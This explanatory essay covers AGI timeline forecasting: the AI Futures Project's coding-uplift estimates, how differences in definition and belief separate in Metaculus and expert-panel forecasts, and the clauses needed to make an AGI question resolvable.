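In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. It now gives more weight to "coding uplift", the ratio of engineers' speed with AI to their speed without it. The simple version of its method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that uplift will be 20 when the automated coder arrives. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or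 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028.

This avoids choosing a horizon, but the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound for it is about 1.04, and starting there would postpone the date to about April 2030. The group also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people guessed the settings for all three and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All the dates in the August update assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible.

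### Differences in definition and differences in belief

Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, argues that most debates about AGI timelines are disagreements about definitions. The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* seems to provide the clearest evidence for this. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116.

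But a better definition wouldn't explain that 69-year gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The respondents seem to have reacted to the wording of the questions, so we can't take either date as what researchers would believe if they had thought about both questions together.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, provides a better example of a difference in definition. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to do four things:

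- pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90 per cent on a test of common-sense language understanding
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

To meet the criteria in the question on the first "general AI system", a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it as a machine, score highly in programming and on a broad set of exam questions, and use a robot to assemble a model car from instructions.

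In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the stronger one. Since both dates come from users of the same site, most of the four-year gap probably reflects the definitions. A definition limited to intellectual tasks would leave out the model-car assembly task, which could bring the second date forward even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

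Another Metaculus question, on human-machine parity by 2040, compares a machine with humans who have the same amount of time. Three experts put identical questions to the machine and to three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from leading universities. The exam lasts two hours, and the experts design it to favour the students. A marker scores the answers without knowing who wrote them. The machine has to beat at least two of the students.

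This specifies the people and the time but requires only one success. If developers could keep entering new systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in 20 exams would be 88 per cent. A forecast of the *first* pass can therefore come true well before any system passes reliably.

The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that assumption an 80 per cent chance. If the panel were a single forecaster, these figures would imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so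 its unconditional median would be later.

Kokotajlo's mid-2028 is a forecast for automating one occupation and the panel's 2050 is for automating nearly every desk job, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much they disagree about AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a definition, so the two years between their medians are closer to a pure difference in belief. Even there, Lifland thinks part of the difference comes from the questions of how reliable an automated coder must be and how to count time on projects that many people work on in parallel. A five-year project with 25 engineers could count as 5 years or as 125.

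Each forecaster can give a date under both definitions, which separates disagreement about the definition from disagreement about the rate of progress. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double every 4 months and requires a horizon of one working month, while another expects them to double every 7 months and requires one working year. Both start from a horizon of 16 hours.

| Belief | Working month | Working year |
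|---|---|---|
| Horizons double every 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

The two forecasters originally predicted 14 and 49 months, a gap of 35. If the first adopts the second's definition, the gap shrinks by 14 months, leaving 21 due to their different beliefs. If the second adopts the first's definition, it shrinks by 25, leaving only 10. There is no single correct split between definition and belief, because each extra doubling adds more months for someone who expects slow doublings. Reporting all four numbers is more informative than calling the disagreement "mostly definitional".

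### A question that someone can settle

A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update objected that the automated coder milestone depends on a choice no company will face, between giving up its engineers and giving up its AI. Either loss would hurt a company badly, so nobody could settle a dispute by looking at what companies do. The project acknowledged the weakness but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another reader complained that the difficulty of a different milestone, AI as good as top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, depends heavily on what "virtually" means, since the definition doesn't state the general form's p.

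A sample question with all five letters might be:

> Before 1 January 2030, will an AI system match experienced professionals on at least 90 per cent of a set of day-long desk tasks, with a success rate of at least 80 per cent and a speed ratio of at least 1?

To be resolvable, it needs these clauses:

| Clause | In the sample question |
|---|---|
| Task set, D | 50 kinds of desk task from ten named occupations, with equal weight. Each takes professionals 6 to 12 hours, and there are 20 unpublished examples of each. |
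| Share, p | 0.9, so the system must pass on at least 45 kinds |
| People, H | Professionals with at least five years of experience who are new to the particular job and don't use AI. One person does each example. |
| Reliability, q | 0.8, so at least 16 of the 20 results must be acceptable. The tester replaces any kind of task on which the professionals don't achieve this. |
| Speed ratio, r | 1, based on hours per acceptable result. Failed attempts and waiting count on both sides. |
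| Judges | Three experts in the occupation, who don't know who did the work. Two must accept it without changes. |
| Machine | One named system on a named host, with one submission per example and no human help |
| Cheating | Counts as failure for people and machines |
| Repeat tests | One test per system, with new examples for each later system |
| Price | No limit |
| Evidence | A named testing organisation publishes the results by the deadline |
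| No test | The question is void |

A forecaster should check how the numbers interact. A machine that succeeds on exactly 80 per cent of examples of every kind will get 16 or more out of 20 only about 63 per cent of the time, so it will almost certainly pass on fewer than 45 kinds. It needs a true success rate of about 87 per cent to have a roughly even chance of reaching 45. Using more examples of each kind would make the test match the stated standard more closely.

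Adding examples makes the test more expensive. The 1,000 examples in this question take professionals about 8,000 hours, which costs $800,000 at $100 an hour. If each of the three judges spends an hour on every human and machine result, judging adds 6,000 hours. Week-long tasks would raise the cost of the professionals' time to about $4 million.

Perhaps nobody will pay for the test, so it matters how the question resolves without one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a system will be good enough by the deadline, and a 50 per cent chance that someone will run the test, whether or not such a system exists. If the question is void without a test, the forecast should be 60 per cent. If it resolves as "no", the forecast should be 30 per cent, although the forecaster's opinion of AI is the same.
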